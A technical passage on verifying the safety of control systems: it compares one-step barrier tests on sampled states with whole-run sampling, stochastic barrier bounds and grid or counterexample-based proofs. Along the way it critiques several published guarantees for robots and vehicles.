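A bound on runs needs two more quantities: the number of steps and the places that runs visit. Let B be the set of states in the barrier region whose next state lies outside it. The test has established that B has probability at most ε under the test distribution. If a run starts inside the region and leaves within H steps, it must leave for the first time at some step, and its state just before lies in B. The probability of leaving is therefore at most the sum of the probabilities of being in B at each step:

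P(exit within H steps) ≤ Σ P(the run is still inside at step k, and its state lies in B), summed over k from 0 to H − 1.

The test does not measure these probabilities, because it drew states from its own distribution. Suppose, however, that at every step the runs still inside visit no state more than C times as densely as the test sampled it. Then each term is at most C·ε, and

P(exit within H steps) ≤ H·C·ε.

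The drifting system attains this bound. With a uniform start, the runs still inside at step k are spread evenly over the interval from 0.001k to 1, with the same density as the test samples, so C = 1. The bound is then 0.001·H, which equals the share of runs in the table. Lowering the general bound therefore requires assuming more about the system.

Even with C = 1, the bound guarantees that at most 0.1% of runs leave within 1,000 steps only if the violation rate for states is at most one in a million. Showing this at 99.999% confidence takes 11.5 million samples without a failure.

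In practice C is usually much larger than 1. In the halving system, the runs occupy only about the lowest thousandth of the interval after ten steps, at 1,024 times the density of the test samples. The bound then exceeds 100%, although only 0.1% of runs ever leave. Engineers design controllers to concentrate runs in this way, for example by steering a car to the centre of its lane or a pole to the upright position from many different starts. This concentration raises C more in higher dimensions. If the runs of a robot with eight state variables stay within a tenth of each variable's range, they fill a hundred-millionth of the state space, and C is at least 100 million for a uniform test. So although the number of samples in a state test does not depend on the dimension, the bound on whole runs does, through C.

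A tester can avoid C by drawing test states from the policy's own runs, taking one randomly chosen step from each. The test then measures the average probability of being in B, and the bound becomes H·ε. But each independent sample now requires a simulated run.

Recent work on learned barriers often guarantees only a single step. In *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) distinguish this guarantee from the claim that a run never leaves the region. For a simulated oscillator with two state variables, they used 27,611 samples to compute a region in which at least 98.13% of states stay inside for one step. They add that reapplying the guarantee at each step while the system remains in the region would help to monitor safety over longer periods.

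That would require the states at each later step to be distributed like the test samples, and Wu and colleagues note that the test distribution is not the true distribution of states. Even if the 98.13% figure did apply again at every step, only about 15% of runs would still be inside after 100 steps. With C = 1, the general bound reaches 100% after 54 steps. The simulated oscillator did much better, and runs from every state in the region stayed safe for 500 steps. When Wu and colleagues allowed the condition to fail on up to 30% of the safe set instead of 1%, they obtained a larger region, but at least 11% of its states led to a violation within 500 steps.

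In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) report figures for both individual states and whole runs of random systems. In a ten-dimensional example with a million samples, the certificate's conditions hold on all but 0.013% of states, with a confidence of 99.9999999%. They report a 99.9994% probability of reaching a goal without entering a forbidden state. This second figure holds only if the conditions are also met on the remaining 0.013% of states, which the test cannot show. Kong and colleagues state this limitation, and their theorem gives no probability for runs if the conditions fail there.

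### When a small failing set does no harm

With additional assumptions, a guarantee for whole runs can hold even if the condition fails in some places. A Lyapunov function is positive away from a target state and decreases along every run, which proves that the system settles at the target. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) lets the function increase on a small set of states and still proves that runs starting slightly inside a region stay in the region and approach the target.

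Their theorem, which is for continuous time, has four main requirements:

1. Outside the failing set, V falls at least at the rate a·V, for a positive constant a.
2. The system's velocity and the gradient of V change only gradually from state to state, and the system never stands still in the region.
3. Where V rises, it rises more slowly than a times its smallest value in the region.
4. Each connected piece of the failing set has a volume below a threshold, which the proof provides.

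The proof compares how much V can gain in a failing piece with how much it loses outside. Because the rate of change of V varies gradually, any state where V rises is surrounded by states where V does not fall fast enough. So while V rises along a run, a tube of fixed radius around the run lies entirely within the failing piece. A small piece has room only for a short tube, and since the system keeps moving at some minimum speed, it soon leaves the piece. By then V has gained little, and it loses more than that before the system reaches the next piece.

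The drifting system does not meet the first requirement. With V = x, V rises at every state, not only on the last 0.1% of the interval. The barrier's one-step condition permits this because it only requires the next state to be inside the region. States that pass can move the run closer to the edge, and they do not offset the states that fail. A test that required V to fall by a fixed fraction at each step would fail throughout the interval.

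These assumptions are hard to verify for a learned system. The threshold depends on the minimum speed and on how fast the dynamics can change, and a simulator without equations provides neither value. The starting region must also be smaller than the region of interest, by a margin that includes the term ε^(1/n), where ε is the volume of the largest failing piece and n is the number of state variables. When ε is one millionth, this term is 0.001 for two state variables, 0.1 for six and 0.32 for twelve.

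### Sampling whole runs

The more common remedy is to sample whole runs and count any run with a violation as a failure. The test then includes the states the policy actually visits, so neither H nor C appears in the bound. To show a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 99.999% confidence, the tester needs 11,500 runs without a violation, or 11.5 million simulated steps if each run has 1,000. For the same result, the state test needs as many steps when C = 1 and far more when C is large.

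Proving from single steps that every run is safe can require many more samples. For a system with four state variables, Rickard and colleagues calculated that the state-pair method they compared with their own would guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰, even with 10¹⁹ samples.

In *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, Akella and Ames (2022) apply run sampling to robots whose dynamics and controllers the tester does not know. For each run, they draw a random starting state and random task settings, such as goal positions, and let the system run for K steps. At each step, they divide the new value of h by the absolute value of the old one, and γ is the smallest ratio over all runs. If γ is zero or higher, no sampled run left the barrier region, and their theorem bounds the probability that a new run leaves it within K steps.

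In a simulation of three wheeled robots that must not collide, 100 runs of 100 steps gave γ = 0.953. Akella and Ames report with 99.9999% confidence that at most 0.14% of runs have a violation. This bound is too low because they set N to 10,000, the number of recorded steps, when the test had only 100 independent runs. The table shows the bounds at the same confidence when N is the number of runs.

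| System | Runs | Steps per run | Reported bound | Bound with N = runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated robots | 100 | 100 | 0.14% | 12.9% |
| Four simulated robots | 100 | 200 | 0.07% | 12.9% |
| Four-legged robot, hardware | 50 | 150 | 0.19% | 24.1% |

The reported bound in the second row is half that in the first because the runs are twice as long, although the test has no more independent starts. Even 10,000 independent steps would not have been enough for the claim in the first row, because a failure rate of 0.14% per step allows up to 14% of 100-step runs to contain a failure.

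Akella and Ames simulated 50,000 more runs with three robots and found a violation rate close to zero. This is much stronger evidence than the original 100 runs, because 50,000 runs without a violation would support a bound of about 0.03% at the same confidence. When they repeated the test on the physical wheeled robots, one of 100 runs violated the barrier, which gives a bound of about 15%.

Longer runs can give a stronger guarantee from the same number of samples. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, calculate that 4,603 simulated runs are enough to validate a set of driving conditions at ε = 0.1% with 99% confidence. They point out that the length of the runs doesn't affect this guarantee, which is correct because they certify an almost-invariant set, and that definition concerns a single step.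 But if all 4,603 runs stay inside the set for K steps, the same calculation also gives 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of new runs leave it within K steps.

Weng and colleagues also show how to make a state test more efficient. If the state can move only a limited distance in one step, it can leave the set only from within that distance of the boundary, so the tester needs to sample only this band. For the drifting system, the band is the last thousandth of the interval, and a single sample there reveals the failure.

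Wang and Jungers obtain a result about whole runs without fixing a horizon. They start N runs at random allowed states, use them to choose a number of steps k, and construct the set of states from which the system stays safe for k steps. If they choose the first k at which no sampled run leaves the safe region on the next step, the probability that the set is not ε almost-invariant is at most (1 − ε)^N/ε. If they instead choose the step at which the last departing run leaves, the bound falls to (1 − ε)^N. The proof for this second choice also limits the share of allowed states that lie in the set but lead out of the safe region at any later time.

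With 1,000 runs of the drifting system, the first rule usually stops within a few steps and returns nearly the whole interval as a 1.6% almost-invariant set. This is correct but useless, since every run eventually leaves. The second rule follows the runs until all of them have left, and almost nothing remains of the set. No simulation can show that a run never leaves, so Wang and Jungers assume that a run will stay if it has remained inside for a long time and its state is close to one it visited before.

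A guarantee from sampled runs applies only to the horizon, starting distribution and policy used in the test. The wheeled robots' runs lasted three seconds. If runs of the drifting system start between 0 and 0.5, a 400-step test never finds a violation, however many runs it includes, but every run leaves the safe set by step 1,001. An operator also cannot simply chain short guarantees together, because the second period starts where the first ended, not at a new random draw from the starting distribution.

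A different starting distribution weakens the guarantee by a known factor. If no starting state is more than D times as likely in service as in the test, the violation rate for runs is at most D·ε. For example, if test starts are spread evenly over a whole warehouse but starts in service are spread evenly over one tenth of it, D is 10. Unlike C, D depends only on where runs start, and no similar factor corrects the guarantee for a change of policy.

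### Many runs in service

A low violation rate for single runs can still mean that a violation is likely over the life of a system. If each run has a violation with probability ε, independently of the others, the probability of at least one violation in n runs is

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

With 10,000 test runs and 99.999% confidence, the lowest rate PAS can certify is 0.23%. If this is the certified violation rate for runs, the probability of at least one violation can be as high as 21% in 100 runs and 90% in 1,000 runs. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test does not show this.

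To limit the probability of any violation in 1,000 runs to 1%, the engineer needs a violation rate of about one in 100,000. Establishing that rate with 99.999% confidence takes about 1.15 million test runs without a violation, or 1,150 for each run in service. At 99% confidence, it still takes about 460 for each run in service. Because the number of test runs grows in proportion to the number of runs in service, testing is feasible in a fast simulator for a small number of robots, but hardly for a fleet that makes millions of runs a year.

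The confidence does not decline with the number of runs in service, because the bound is either true or false for all of them. However, the formula assumes independent runs, and the runs of a fleet of robots on the same icy road are not independent. The expected number of violations is still at most n·ε, or 2.3 in 1,000 runs at the certified rate, but the violations may all occur on the same day.

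### An average over starting states

The violation rate for runs is also an average over the starting states in the test. If the system and the policy are both deterministic, a given starting state leads to a violation either every time or never. A rate of 0.1% then means that 0.1% of the starting states always lead to a violation.

Suppose a warehouse has 1,000 charging stations, robots start from each equally often, and the path from one station always leads into a shelf. The average violation rate is 0.1%, but the robot assigned to that station crashes on every run. A test of 460 runs from random stations, enough to certify a violation rate of at most 1% at 99% confidence, has a 63% chance of missing that station. If the runs involved no randomness, the tester could find it by simulating one run from each station, but most systems have a continuous range of starting states that can't be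 listed this way.

Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use an average of this kind to decide how large a learned safe set should be. In one example, a neural network has learned from which states three cars can avoid each other. Lin and Bansal draw random starting states from the set, follow the learned policy from each and count the runs with a collision. They then use the binomial formula to bound the unsafe share of the set. An earlier method accepted only sets with no observed collisions. Allowing some collisions increased the volume of the set from 0.56 to 0.81, while the certified safety level fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

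The lower level is an average over the enlarged set, and the additional risk may be spread unevenly. If the true rates equal these bounds and the starts are uniform, about 0.08% of the starts in the added part are unsafe, which is three times the average for the enlarged set and about 80 times the rate in the original set. An operator who often starts the cars in the added part would then take a greater risk than the certified average.

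A tester can reduce this problem by dividing the starting states into regions and certifying each one separately. Certifying a violation rate of at most 0.1% in each of ten regions, with 99.999% confidence for all ten together, takes about 13,800 runs per region without a violation, or 138,000 in total. Certifying only the average over all starting states, at the same rate and confidence, takes about 11,500. Each regional result is still an average, so a dangerous starting state can remain undetected among safe ones nearby.

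## Barriers for systems with random dynamics

If gusts or slippery patches disturb a system at random, the same starting state can lead to a violation in some runs and not in others. Each starting state has an exit probability, the probability that a run from there enters a forbidden state within H steps. A barrier for a random system gives an upper limit on this probability for every permitted starting state, not just on average.

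### Why zero violations is usually out of reach

Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give a simple example. A controller must keep a position within a safe set, the range from −1 to 1. At each step it can choose any next position, but a disturbance drawn from the standard normal distribution then shifts it. The best choice is always 0, and even then the disturbance has about a 32% chance of pushing the position out of the safe set at each step. Within ten steps, about 98% of runs have left the safe set.

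Weaker noise makes exits rarer but doesn't rule them out, because a normal distribution has no largest value. A certificate of zero violations would have to cover every possible disturbance. Casablanca, Schön and colleagues point out in *LUCID* that, under unbounded noise, whether a system is safe generally has no yes-or-no answer, only a probability below 1.

If the disturbances have a known limit, an engineer can require the one-step condition to hold for the worst of them, which makes zero violations possible again. Cosner and colleagues object that this often makes the controller too cautious, since the worst disturbance is rare.

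A 2021 paper claimed that, in continuous time, a condition on a barrier's expected rate of change could guarantee safety with probability 1, and at least five later papers relied on its theorem. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproves the theorem with a counterexample. The system is Brownian motion, a continuous random movement with no drift. The safe states are x ≥ 0, and the barrier is h(x) = x. The condition requires the expected rate of change of h to be at least −h. The expected rate is zero, so the condition holds at every safe state. Yet a run that starts at x = 1 has a 32% chance of crossing 0 within one unit of time and a 92% chance within 100.

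So and colleagues also derived a condition that does guarantee safety with probability 1. It subtracts σ²/h from the expected rate of change of h, where σ is the strength of the noise in h. This term grows without limit as h approaches zero, so the push away from the boundary must do the same unless the noise fades there. The push must also grow fast enough, because under constant noise a push proportional to 1/√h still lets some runs reach the boundary. No motor or brake can supply unlimited force, so most guarantees for noisy systems instead bound the probability of exit over a finite horizon.

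### The stochastic barrier

A stochastic barrier is a function B that is zero or higher everywhere and takes high values in dangerous states. It has three constants, γ, λ and c, and must meet three conditions:

1. B(x) ≤ γ for every x in X₀;
2. B(x) ≥ λ for every x in Xᵤ;
3. E[B(x⁺) | x] ≤ B(x) + c for every x outside Xᵤ.

Here x⁺ is the random next state, and E is the average over the disturbance. The conditions resemble Samari and colleagues' certificate with a growth limit, except that γ now stands for the initial level and the growth limit applies only on average. A single gust may raise B by far more than c if other outcomes lower B. The theory goes back to Harold Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*.

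From these conditions it follows that

P(the run enters a forbidden state within H steps) ≤ (γ + cH)/λ.

The proof uses an inequality about supermartingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value is never higher than the current one. A gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game is an example. Suppose a gambler starts with 10 dollars, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching 100. On average the gambler ends with at most 10 dollars. If the chance of reaching 100 is p, the average is at least 100p, so p cannot exceed 10%. Ville's inequality generalizes this bound. A supermartingale that starts at W₀ and never becomes negative reaches λ with probability at most W₀/λ.

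B is not itself a supermartingale when c is positive, because it may grow. The proof therefore adds all the growth that is still allowed:

W_k = B(x_k) + c(H − k).

In each step, B grows by at most c on average and the second term falls by c, so W does not grow on average. W starts at no more than γ + cH and stays non-negative until step H. If the run enters a forbidden state by step H, B is at least λ there, and so is W. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the run enters a forbidden state by step H is at most (γ + cH)/λ. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) contains the lemma in this form. Condition 3 need not hold inside Xᵤ, because the proof can stop the run when it enters that set. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) uses such a stopped process.

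The same theorem applies to a control barrier function h, which is high in safe states, if h never exceeds some value M. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) starts its proof with M − h, which is never negative and serves as B. The unsafe level is then λ = M, and B starts at M − h(x₀) for a run from x₀.

The barrier gives only an upper bound on the exit probability. Dynamic programming can compute the exact probability by working backwards from the last step, but this becomes impractical when the system has many dimensions. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) connects the two methods by proving the barrier bound from the dynamic programming equations.

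### The bound with and without growth

Suppose that wind and steering errors multiply a car's distance from the lane centre by either 1.5 or 0.5 at each step, with equal probability. The average factor is 1, so B(x) = x satisfies condition 3 with c = 0. If the car starts 0.09 metres from the centre and the lane boundary is at 0.9 metres, the probability that it leaves the lane is at most 0.09/0.9 = 10% over any number of steps. The true probability is between 6.7% and 10%. It is below the bound because a car that crosses the boundary usually lands somewhat beyond it.

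*k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) starts from this version, which covers runs of any length. But a useful certificate with c = 0 requires a special kind of noise. According to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021), the supermartingale property presupposes a stable system whose noise vanishes at its equilibrium. The car's disturbance, for example, vanishes at the lane centre, so a run that gets close to the centre tends to stay there.

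If the noise never disappears, c must usually be positive. Casablanca and colleagues use the example x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where w is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. Runs start between −0.5 and 0.5, and states at least 0.9 from zero are forbidden. With B(x) = x², the average next value of B is 0.25x² + 0.01, so B grows by at most 0.01 per step on average, and c = 0.01. B is at most 0.25 at the start and at least 0.81 in the forbidden states. The probability of reaching a forbidden state within 15 steps is therefore at most (0.25 + 0.15)/0.81, or 49%. Higher powers of x give much better bounds here.

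| Barrier | γ | λ | c | Bound for 15 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 49% | none (above 100%) |
| x⁴ | 0.0625 | 0.656 | 0.00036 | 10% | 64% |
| x⁸ | 0.0039 | 0.430 | 0.0000051 | 0.9% | 2.1% |

The true exit probability is below one in ten billion for both horizons, so even the best of these bounds is far too pessimistic. Casablanca and colleagues' software learned a barrier for this system from sampled transitions, with γ = 0.006, λ = 1 and c = 0.004. It certified a safety probability of 93.07% over 15 steps, which allows almost 7% of runs to end in a violation even though the system is very safe.

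Ville's inequality is loose partly because it ignores the size of the noise. Cosner and colleagues replace it with Freedman's inequality, which uses two more facts about each step: h never falls more than δ below its expected value, and its variance is at most σ². If h falls by at most c per step on average, then

P(exit within H steps) ≤ (v/(a + v))^(a+v) · e^a,

where a = (h(x₀) − cH)/δ and v = σ²H/δ². This bound doesn't require h to have a maximum. For example, take c = 0, H = 100, δ = 1, a starting value of 5 and a maximum of 10. Ville's inequality gives 50% whatever the noise. Freedman's gives 0.3% for σ = 0.1, but 63% for σ = 0.5. Cosner and colleagues derive a range of parameters in which their bound is the better one.

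### Noise in the system and limits of the data

The exit probability describes the disturbances in future runs. The confidence 1 − β describes the data from which an engineer derived the bound. Schön, Zhong and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Learning of Safety Barriers*, keep the two apart in their problem statement. In the notation used here, a full guarantee reads:

With confidence 1 − β over the draw of the N samples, a run from any state in X₀ enters a forbidden state within H steps with probability at most p.

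For example, if β = 0.001% and p = 5%, the data are very unlikely to be misleading, but up to 5% of runs may contain a violation even when the bound is correct.

More data can lower β and shrink the safety margin needed to cover estimation errors, but a correct bound cannot be lower than the system's true exit probability. If 3% of runs from some starting state end in a violation, only a better controller or less noise can reduce that rate.

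A single future run can violate safety only if the data were misleading or the run was unlucky despite a correct bound, so an engineer can add the probabilities of these two events. The total here is at most 5.001%.

A test on sampled states adds a third number, the violation rate ε for states. Ville's inequality then covers only the runs that avoid the failing states, so the bound must add the probability of visiting one. With C as before, the largest factor by which runs visit a state more densely than the test sampled it,

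P(exit within H steps) ≤ (γ + cH)/λ + (H + 1)·C·ε.

The second term can be much larger than the first.

### Proving the conditions or sampling them

Kong and colleagues developed methods for both cases, so their results show what a complete check costs. They study stochastic differential equations, which describe systems in continuous time with a drift f and Brownian noise of strength g. For a single state variable, the expected rate of change of a function V is

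V′(x)·f(x) + ½·g(x)²·V″(x).

The second term accounts for noise, which changes the average of a curved function even without drift. Their certificate V is non-negative, at most 1 on the initial set and at least λ on the unsafe set. Its expected rate of change must be negative everywhere outside the unsafe and goal sets. The probability of reaching the goal without first entering the unsafe set is then at least 1 − 1/λ, so a 95% guarantee needs λ = 20. They can use c = 0 even if the noise persists, because a run counts as finished when it reaches the goal, so V need not decrease there.

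The first method, hard-constraint training, penalises worst-case values over whole cells of the state space, as Kranzlmüller and colleagues do, so zero loss proves that the conditions hold at every state. During training, the algorithm saves memory by splitting the cells with the largest penalties and merging neighbouring cells that meet the conditions by a wide margin. For a system with two state variables, it needed 607 cells, while an earlier method needed 92,911.

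The second method uses the scenario approach. It first trains the network in the ordinary way, then fixes all weights except those of the last layer. V is linear in the last layer's weights, so the algorithm can find them with a linear program that imposes the conditions at N random states. This step was needed in every experiment, because the trained network violated a condition at one or more sampled states.

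The table compares the two methods on an inverted pendulum and on systems whose noise is proportional to the state. All the hard-constraint runs certified 95%. The scenario runs used a million samples and a confidence of 99.9999999%.

| System | Time, hard constraints | Time, scenario | Scenario probability | States the scenario version may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 2 variables | 7 minutes | 30 seconds | 99.7% | 0.0056% |
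| Proportional noise, 3 variables | 11 minutes | 93 seconds | 99.991% | 0.013% |
| Proportional noise, 4 variables | 71 minutes | 31 seconds | 99.991% | 0.0056% |
| Proportional noise, 5 variables | 32 hours | 31 seconds | 99.9% | 0.0056% |
| Proportional noise, 10 variables | not run | 94 seconds | 99.9994% | 0.013% |

The scenario version offers the weaker guarantee, although it looks better in every column, because its probabilities are calculated on the assumption that the conditions also hold at the states in the last column. The extra term derived above shows how much this assumption could matter. It would be about 13% for a discrete-time system with the ten-variable figures, runs of 1,000 steps and C = 1, while the certificate itself allows an exit probability of only 0.0006%.

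The hard-constraint method's 95% figure has no such gap, and it involves no confidence level because the method proves the conditions from the equations. Kong and colleagues also used the method to train a controller and its certificate together. This took about 23 hours for a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables. In this system and three others, all simulated runs reached the goal safely.

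### Estimating the average from data

Both methods require the functions f and g. Schön and colleagues instead use only N observed transitions, each consisting of a random state and its successor. Condition 3 makes this difficult because it concerns the average of B over all possible successors of a state, while the data contain only one successor for each sampled state and none for most states.

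Their solution is a conditional mean embedding, which estimates this average as a weighted sum over the observed successors:

E[B(x⁺) | x] ≈ Σ wᵢ(x)·B(xᵢ⁺).

The weights come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are, so transitions that began near x count most. To allow for estimation error, Schön and colleagues tighten condition 3 to

Σ wᵢ(x)·B(xᵢ⁺) ≤ B(x) + c − r·b·κ.

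Here r is the largest allowed error in the embedding, b limits the complexity of B, and κ depends on the kernel. If the true embedding lies within r of the estimate with confidence 1 − β, a barrier that meets the tightened condition at every state also meets the original one with that confidence. The exit bound then follows as before.

The method does not require the dynamics to take a particular form, such as linear or polynomial equations. It does require that the transitions are independent and start from uniformly random states, that the true embedding belongs to the family of functions the kernel can represent, and that the engineer knows r. Formulas for r exist, but Schön and colleagues describe them as excessively conservative, so practitioners often choose r by hand or calibrate it on data. If they choose it by hand, they have not established the stated confidence.

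The algorithm also represents B and the estimated dynamics with a limited number of sine and cosine waves. Schön and colleagues leave quantifying the resulting error to future work.

They tested the method with 1,000 transitions per system and a horizon of five steps. The first system has two state variables, and its initial and unsafe sets lie close together. With 35 wave frequencies, the method certified a safety probability of 36.3%. With 99 frequencies, γ fell from 0.277 to 0.263 and c from 0.072 to 0.047, which raised the certified probability to 50.0%. In 10,000 simulated runs from one starting state, the safety probability was between 85% and 88%. Part of the gap between the certified and simulated probabilities may reflect a real difference in risk, because the certificate also covers starting states more dangerous than this one.

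The second system is closer to reinforcement learning in practice. A neural network trained with TD3, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, steers a car past a slower one. Over five steps, or 2.5 seconds, the method certified a safety probability of 53.7%. This figure uses r = 0, so it applies to the estimated dynamics, with no stated confidence that it holds for the real ones. At r = 0.021, the certified probability fell to 5.07%.

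Even the 5.07% depends on an inaccurate estimate. At r = 0.021, the margin r·b·κ is 0.897, on a scale where forbidden states start at 1. Because γ + 5c is below 0.95, c is below 0.19, so the estimated average must be at least 0.7 below B(x) at every state. At the state where B is lowest, the true average over the next states cannot be below B(x), so the estimate there must be too low by at least 0.7. The theorem still holds, because it allows for errors up to the margin. With an accurate estimate, no useful certificate would exist at this r.

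### Planning with a learned model

*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) presents PECTS, which uses the stochastic condition while choosing actions, whereas the overtaking controller was complete before anyone tried to certify it. PECTS is designed for robots whose dynamics and safe set are initially unknown. A group of neural networks learns to predict the mean and spread of the next state, and another network learns a barrier h from sensor readings that label nearby states as safe or unsafe. At each step, a planner simulates many action sequences, discards or repairs those that break the barrier condition, and carries out the first action of the best remaining sequence.

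The condition is E[h(x⁺)] ≥ κ·h(x), where κ is now a constant that Kaypak and colleagues set to 0.95. Computing this average for a neural network would be slow. They therefore limit how fast h can change from state to state, by a constant L, and check a stricter condition:

h(predicted mean) − L·(predicted spread) ≥ κ·h(x).

The spread is the square root of the total predicted variance. If the model is right, a plan that passes this check also satisfies the original condition.

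Kaypak and colleagues give two bounds on the exit probability. The first, Freedman's bound from Cosner and colleagues, requires a limit δ on how far h can fall below its expected value. Because h lies between −1 and 1, δ = 2 always works, but this value is hundreds of times larger than a typical disturbance in their experiments. The second bound allows rare falls larger than δ. For normal noise, the engineer can choose any δ, and the bound adds H·e^(−δ²/2σ²) to account for the chance that some step exceeds it.

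The difference is large. The table shows both bounds for the noise of their simulated car, at a state with h = 0.1 and with the best δ from a small set of candidates.

| Horizon | Time | First bound | Second bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 0.5 seconds | 91% | 0.09% |
| 50 steps | 1 second | 98% | 37% |
| 100 steps | 2 seconds | above 99% | 99% |

Kaypak and colleagues found the same pattern along a simulated run. The first bound stayed close to 100% throughout, while the second was near zero for a horizon of 25 steps and rose near the walls for longer horizons. This happens because both bounds multiply the starting value of h by κ^H, which is 0.006 after 100 steps, so almost none of the initial margin is left. An episode in the experiments lasts up to 1,000 or 2,000 steps, so neither bound is useful for a whole episode.

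The bounds also require the condition to hold for the real system, not only for the learned model. Kaypak and colleagues show that

E[h(x⁺)] ≥ κ·h(x) + s − L·(e₁ + e₂),

where s is the amount by which the chosen action exceeds the stricter condition, e₁ limits the error in the predicted mean, and e₂ limits how far the model underestimates the spread. If s is at least L·(e₁ + e₂), the original condition holds. Otherwise the shortfall accumulates. With L = 1, a shortfall of 0.002 at every step can reduce the expected value of h by up to 0.04 in total, which is a large part of a margin of 0.1.

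The paper assumes that e₁ and e₂ exist but does not estimate them from data, so its exit bounds have no confidence level. The bounds also apply only if the learned barrier region lies inside the true safe set.

Kaypak and colleagues tested PECTS on three simulated robots, with two tasks each. They trained five policies per task and evaluated each on the same 200 episodes. None of the 6,000 episodes contained a violation. For a policy with no violations in 200 episodes, the simplest bound gives 99% confidence that at most 2.3% of its episodes would contain one.

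Three reinforcement learning methods that limit the average cost were safe in 77% to 100% of episodes, depending on the method and the task. The closest competitor used the same kind of planner with a learned classifier of unsafe states instead of the barrier. It had no violations in five of the six tasks, but in the sixth, where a car follows a circular path between walls, 10.5% of its episodes were unsafe.

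## Checking every state instead of a sample

A test on random states cannot rule out a defect at a state it missed. If the one-step condition provably holds at every state, the violation rate ε is zero, so H and C no longer matter and the induction covers runs of any length. Such a proof needs information beyond the samples, either the system's equations or a limit on how quickly its behaviour changes from one state to another.

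### Filling the gaps between grid points

Suppose that h changes by at most L₁ per unit of distance, and that two states a distance r apart have successors at most L₂·r apart. The numbers L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants. The one-step condition requires h(F(x)) ≥ 0, and this value differs by at most L₁·L₂·r between the two states. If every state in the barrier region lies within r of a grid point, and every grid point satisfies

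h(F(x)) ≥ L₁·L₂·r,

then h(F(x)) is at least zero throughout the region. The right side is the slack that the grid points need to cover the states between them.

The slowly drifting system shows the advantage of this test over random sampling. Its state rises by 0.0001 per step, the barrier is h = 1 − x, and both Lipschitz constants are 1. If we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 100 cells and check the midpoint of each, then r = 0.005. At the last midpoint, 0.995, h(F(x)) is 0.0049, which is less than the slack, so the test rejects the barrier. A test on 10,000 random states had a 37% chance of missing this defect.

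The drawback is the number of points required. In a cube with sides of length 1, a grid with spacing s has (1/s)ⁿ points for n state variables, and no state is more than s√n/2 from the nearest point. The table uses a spacing of 0.01 and writes L for L₁·L₂.

| State variables | Grid points | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.005·L |
| 3 | 1 million | 0.009·L |
| 6 | 10¹² | 0.012·L |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | 0.014·L |

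A computer that checks a billion points per second can check the three-dimensional grid in a millisecond but needs nearly four months for the eight-dimensional one. A spacing of 0.1 reduces the eight-dimensional grid to 100 million points but raises the required slack to 0.14·L, which many valid barriers don't have.

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, let the slack vary from place to place. Their method needs no equations. Its inputs are sampled states, one or more actions tried at each, and the resulting next states. It also assumes a known Lipschitz constant L for the system. The algorithm joins the sampled states into triangles (simplices in higher dimensions) and makes h linear on each triangle. At every corner x, with successor x⁺, it requires

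h(x⁺) > γ·h(x) + b·L·c,

where b is the steepest slope of h, c is the longest side of the triangle, and γ is a non-negative number chosen for that triangle. Every other state in the triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and h takes the same average there. The successor of an average state is not exactly the average of the successors, and the term b·L·c covers the difference. Small triangles need little slack, so the designer can sample densely only where the condition is tight.

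The algorithm searches for h and γ together by solving a series of convex problems, each of which took 1 to 110 seconds. Strong and colleagues tested it on three systems, each with two state variables.

| System | Observed transitions | Iterations until a valid barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no input | 441 | 34 |
| Linear, one input | 9,261 | 10 |
| Nonlinear, no input | 10,201 | 12 |

For the linear system with an input, the safe set was nearly as large as possible. For the nonlinear system, it was larger than a set derived from a standard Lyapunov function. A variant that places samples where they are most needed did not reduce the number of transitions used on the first system, which was 453 with the variant.

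The slack restricts which safe sets the method can find. In the nonlinear example, L is 4.05 and c is about 0.028, so a state on the edge of the region must move at least 0.11 units inwards in one step, in a state space only 2 units wide. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that they can only certify sets that contract at the edge. Their linear system without an input meets this requirement easily, since each step shrinks all distances by more than 40%. The cart's correct barrier, h = d − v²/10, would fail it, because full braking at the edge keeps h at zero.

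### Searching for a counterexample

An engineer who has the system's equations can replace the grid with a solver that searches the continuous state space. The usual procedure, counterexample-guided synthesis, is a loop:

1. Train h on sampled states.
2. Have the solver look for a state that breaks one of the barrier conditions.
3. If it finds one, add that state and some neighbours to the training data, and return to step 1.
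4. If it proves that no such state exists, stop. The barrier is valid.

For the faulty cart barrier, h = d − v²/20, the solver could return the state with a gap of 7 metres and a speed of 10. Under full braking, this state raises the training loss from zero to 3.5, so the next round of training changes h there.

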